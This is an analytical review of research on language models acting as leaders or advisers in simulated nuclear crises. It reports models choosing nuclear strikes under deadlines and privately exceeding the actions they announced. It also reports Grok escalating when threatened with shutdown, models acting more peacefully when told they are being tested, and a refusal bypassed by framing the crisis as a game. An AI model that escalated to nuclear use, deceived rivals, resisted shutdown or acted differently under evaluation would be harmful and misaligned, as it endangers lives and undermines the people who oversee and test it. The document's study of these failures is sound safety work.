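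Some models may also respond less to repetition than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing. The largest drop among the language models it compared was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%. Stronger models can be much more responsive to what a partner does. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection.

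That kind of conditional cooperation can keep self-interested rivals at peace as long as each expects to need the other's cooperation again. It gives much less protection when one side believes a single move could settle the contest for good, as it might in a race to superintelligence or a first strike meant to disarm an enemy.

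## Models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Real nuclear crises are rare, so researchers have put language models in charge of invented countries, or asked them to advise real ones, and counted how often the models choose nuclear weapons. The rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, sometimes for the same model.

The work began in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of the models escalated early. Peaceful actions were more common than escalating ones, but most models took violent or nuclear action on rare occasions. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

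In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

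### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and far more warheads (1,944 against 347). The other had a much larger army and a leader whose profile described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

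On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced publicly what it intended to do, and chose privately what it would really do. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither could react until the next turn. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a number (−95 for complete surrender, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 1,000 for all-out nuclear war) but showed the models only the descriptions.

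The simulation also produced accidents. Whenever a side acted at the nuclear level, even if it only made a threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace its choice with one up to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the move was an accident.

The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Deaths did not affect who won. These rules help explain one of Payne's more alarming findings, that in about 650 choices no model picked any of the eight available concessions. A concession automatically lost territory and gained nothing in return. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions,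 which happened 45 times.

### How many games went nuclear

Accounts of the tournament differ on what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. Payne uses it in one place for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and in another for the share of games with at least some tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, because each would be 20 of the 21 games.

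The counts for each model fit the second reading. Claude reached level 450 or higher in 12 of its 14 games, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9 (a model's game against itself counts twice). Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in GPT-5.2's game against itself, so at most 20 games could have had a side reach level 450.

But "450 or higher" includes two actions, at 850 and 950, that threaten a strategic attack without launching one. Payne counts three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat below 95%.

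All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 (a campaign of several tactical strikes) in the other.

These choices were also rarer than a count by game suggests. The paper's appendix lists 28 choices of 450 or higher made before a game's final turn, and final turns could have added at most 42 more, so they made up between 4% and 11% of all choices. An average game contained about 31 choices, so a low rate per choice can still produce a high rate per game, as it did in Xu and colleagues' 30-round runs.

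Using nuclear weapons seldom made the other side back down. After those 28 choices, the rival de-escalated only four times.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

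| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and acted accordingly. Its rivals learned that they could pressure it safely, and it lost every game. According to the appendix, its rate of tactical nuclear use was 17% in these games and 100% in games with a deadline.

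In one simulated crisis, two states were competing for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Given the rules, this was sound reasoning. While more turns remain, a side that is behind can hold back and recover later. On the last turn, holding back guarantees a loss, and the game has no worse outcome, so a strike with any chance of success is the better choice. A government that took deaths into account would have a worse outcome to fear than losing a mine. If a player ignored deaths, greater capability would only make it more reliable at finding the winning strike.

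Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint, describing its strikes as limited to military targets, avoiding population centres in its plans, and never deliberately choosing all-out war. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training is the cause.

GPT-5.2's results changed sharply, but they come from only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as none of four games versus six of eight would still appear about one time in sixteen. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another, a leader facing overthrow was told that "all options must be considered". The scenarios' wording may therefore have had as much effect as the deadlines. Still, Claude's and Gemini's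 average actions hardly changed, so GPT-5.2 was unusually sensitive to something in those scenarios. An evaluator who had tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it the safest of the three models.

### Skill without restraint

Claude was the best forecaster in the tournament, but its foresight did not make it the most restrained leader. Its predictions of a rival's next action were off by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, and overall it neither overestimated nor underestimated its rivals by much. Yet it reached level 450 in more games than either of them, and it made strategic nuclear threats in 64% of its games.

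Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the transcripts show how Claude used its skill. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which earned it a reputation for reliability. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, it usually did more than it had announced. In the open-ended games, it also correctly judged that GPT-5.2 would back down and pressed harder, as the invented government with a spy did in the earlier bargaining example.

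The forecasts failed when a rival changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory with one turn left. Because GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, Claude judged that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat on the turn when GPT-5.2 struck.

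Noticing a danger did not reliably lead to caution either. While playing against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Johnson and colleagues had hoped that AI would be safer if it monitored its own thinking better, but here Claude noticed its possible error and this had no effect on its choice.

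The accidents were a simpler test of judgement, and the models did badly. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling their rivals that a move had been unintended, and none ever did. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, which is close to the error Jervis described in human leaders. Gemini planned to exploit one of its own accidents, because the accident had made it look more reckless than it was. An honest explanation might not have worked, since an aggressor could offer the same excuse, but the models had little to lose by trying.

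### Asking for advice instead

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (NDM Bench) tests models on written scenarios rather than in a game they can win. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues then varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, such as a warning that the nation's survival was at stake, to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

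In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random.

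The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added pressure did. The share of nuclear options averaged 31% across the eight models when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early and there is no correct answer to compare the models' choices with.

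All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, since one that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would score about the same (0.85 to the power of 5 is 44%). Some disagreements were between two kinds of conventional action. But on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a president who asked once could get either.

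Asking the same question several times would help with some models more than others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the answers recommending nuclear use came from prompts to which it gave inconsistent answers, so a user who took the most common of several answers would probably avoid many of them. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, giving the same answer every time on 72% of prompts, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. In the Hot Mess study's terms, its tendency to recommend nuclear use was closer to bias than to variance.

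A model's restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other questions. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, 58% of the time, but refused to cooperate in 69% of its answers on arms control. All eight models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### Why the results are so far apart

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference. On NDM Bench, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. In Payne's tournament, it reached level 450 in 9 of its 14 games. Touchent (2026) tested it a third way in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, with one decision at the end of an invented crisis. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, that this was the last round, and that the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of its English-language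 runs.

| | NDM Bench | Payne's games | Touchent's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | A single question | Up to 40 turns | One move after nine fixed rounds |
| Opponent | Only described | Another model, which reacts | Only described |
| What the model must do | Recommend an action | Win a contest for territory | Win |
| Options | 5, of which 2 are nuclear | 30, of which 10 are nuclear | 11, of which 2 are nuclear |
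| Deadline | None built in | In 12 of 21 games | Always the last round |
| Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | Under 0.01% of answers | 64% of games (450 or higher) | 100% of English runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than individual choices. The eight models on NDM Bench recommended nuclear use in about 0.7% of their escalation answers. If players in Payne's games had used nuclear weapons at that rate, and each of the 31 choices in a game had been independent, about a fifth of the games would have included nuclear use. At Gemini's rate of 1.9%, the share would have been 45%.

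However, this cannot explain GPT-5.2's results. It made about 20 choices per game, so at its NDM Bench rate, it would have used nuclear weapons in fewer than one game in 500.

The presence of an opponent explains more of the difference between games and single questions. In a game, each side's move changes the situation the other faces, so a crisis can escalate step by step to a point that neither side would have recommended at the start. A single question describes one moment, with no opponent to respond. Yet GPT-5.2 launched every time in Touchent's test, which had no live opponent, so a long exchange of threats is not necessary for a launch. Like the games in which GPT-5.2 turned aggressive, his test told the model to win and gave it a last chance to do so.

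### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came across the same possibility by accident. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes, and play was calmer still. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

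League and Dawson suggest that escalation may depend more on the objectives a game sets than on the models' dispositions. But they ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's games, theirs also left out the objectives and let the models write their moves freely, and they say they do not know which difference mattered.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, blame the models' escalation on their training data. Writing about nuclear strategy deals heavily with threats, deterrence and how to fight a nuclear war, and much less with how to de-escalate. A model that learned strategy from these texts would tend to escalate regardless of its instructions.

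Evidence supports both explanations. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports on a simulated crisis over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the prompt primed the models for coercion, the rate of escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6%, and every model became more aggressive. The models were the same in both conditions, so the instructions must have caused the difference.

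Touchent held the instructions fixed and changed the language. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to write its analysis in. The model launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% of the time in Japanese.

The models' reasoning in Japanese often brought up civilians and morality, though the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent connects this with how Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons, which would support Panda and Reddie's view that the training text matters. The effect was far from universal. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most or nearly all runs in every language, so they had little restraint that switching languages could strengthen.

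An objective can thus push a model towards escalation, and the model's training affects how easily this happens. If the objective turned out to be the main cause, that would do little to reassure a government, because military staffs work to objectives and would give them to an AI adviser too.

### How far to trust a wargame

The criticisms of these games apply to human wargames too. League and Dawson point out that most wargames they have reviewed, including ones meant as serious analysis, have few runs, weak controls and no proper measure of statistical significance. Players' backgrounds and moods vary, and so do the referees. Games also give players a strong bias towards action, because people who come to play a wargame want to do something. AI players remove the fatigue and the scheduling problems, which makes hundreds of runs practical, but they can lose track of the facts in a long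 game, and small changes in wording can alter their answers.

How researchers get models to play can also affect the result. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore come from models he had already steered past a refusal. Refusal is a real safeguard, but a military user could apparently remove it by calling the crisis an exercise.

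Models also answer questions about war differently when they recognise a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. He varied the war's chance of success, public support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the prompts, he added an opening sentence to tell the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

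That sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3 and made all 20 models less willing. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This shift happened mostly because success and public support had less influence, since the influence of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall relative to the other factors.

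Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. They may have taken the sentence as a hint about what mattered. But a general would not normally include it, so a safety test that tells a model it is being tested could make the model look more peaceful than it would be when advising a general. The result without the sentence also suggests that better foresight may not prevent war. If a high chance of success is what makes a model most willing to start a war, a more capable model that finds a better war plan may become more willing to use it.

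Wargames are better at showing that a failure can happen than at showing how often it would. Payne's games show that a model can exercise restraint while it has time and then turn to nuclear weapons when time runs out, but they don't establish how often a real GPT-5.2 adviser would do so.

### Larger and newer models

Neither Payne's tournament nor NDM Bench isolates capability, because the models also differed in training, as they did in Xu and colleagues' study.

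Touchent's results come somewhat closer because they include larger and smaller models from the same companies. The table shows how often each model launched in the English runs, with 30 runs planned per figure. Opus is Anthropic's largest model here and Haiku its smallest. Google's Pro is larger than its Flash.

| Model | Losing badly | Level with the enemy | Winning comfortably |
|---|---|---|---|
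| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |

Launch rates do not rise or fall steadily with model size. Among the Claude models, the middle one was the most dangerous and the smallest launched least overall. But the larger models distinguished better between situations. Opus never launched when it was level or ahead, and launched nine times in ten when a launch was the only way to win. Gemini Pro was also more sensitive than Flash to whether a launch was necessary.

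This pattern is roughly what we would expect if greater capability improved a model's judgement but not its goals. A more capable model uses fewer nuclear weapons in wars it is already winning, which would prevent some catastrophes, but it still uses them when it sees no other way to achieve its objective. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers models from two companies in one invented crisis, and the models also belong to different generations, which makes them harder to compare.

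More reasoning did not produce more restraint in Touchent's test. Instructing Claude Sonnet to write out a full analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93% in the scenario it was already winning. The same instruction in Japanese raised the rate only from 0% to 7%. Longer reasoning seems to have strengthened the line of thought the model already favored. However, the instruction may have changed more than the amount of reasoning, and Touchent otherwise ran the reasoning models at low effort.

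*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports informal experiments on the models of late 2026. In one, an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of the model's own civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American, but it struck in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. It cited proportionality and the laws of war as its reasons, never nationality. The smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of this pattern and the larger Opus 5.5 did not show it, so the middle model again did worst.

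Differences between companies' models were larger. Fitoussi told models managing a minor naval incident that they would be shut down that night if they de-escalated. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, although it had always de-escalated without that threat, and it kept escalating even when doing so carried a 60% risk of war. Claude, GPT and Mistral's model always de-escalated, and the Chinese model Kimi nearly always did. But in a game that rewarded striking first, Mistral's model annihilated an opponent that had made no threat. A government that had tested the model only on the naval incident would not have expected this.

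Researchers could come closer to isolating the effect of capability by varying a single model's thinking time, as in TasteVal, and running the model through the same crisis with and without a deadline. This would take far more games than Payne ran. A researcher would need about 58 games at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 50% to 75% of games.
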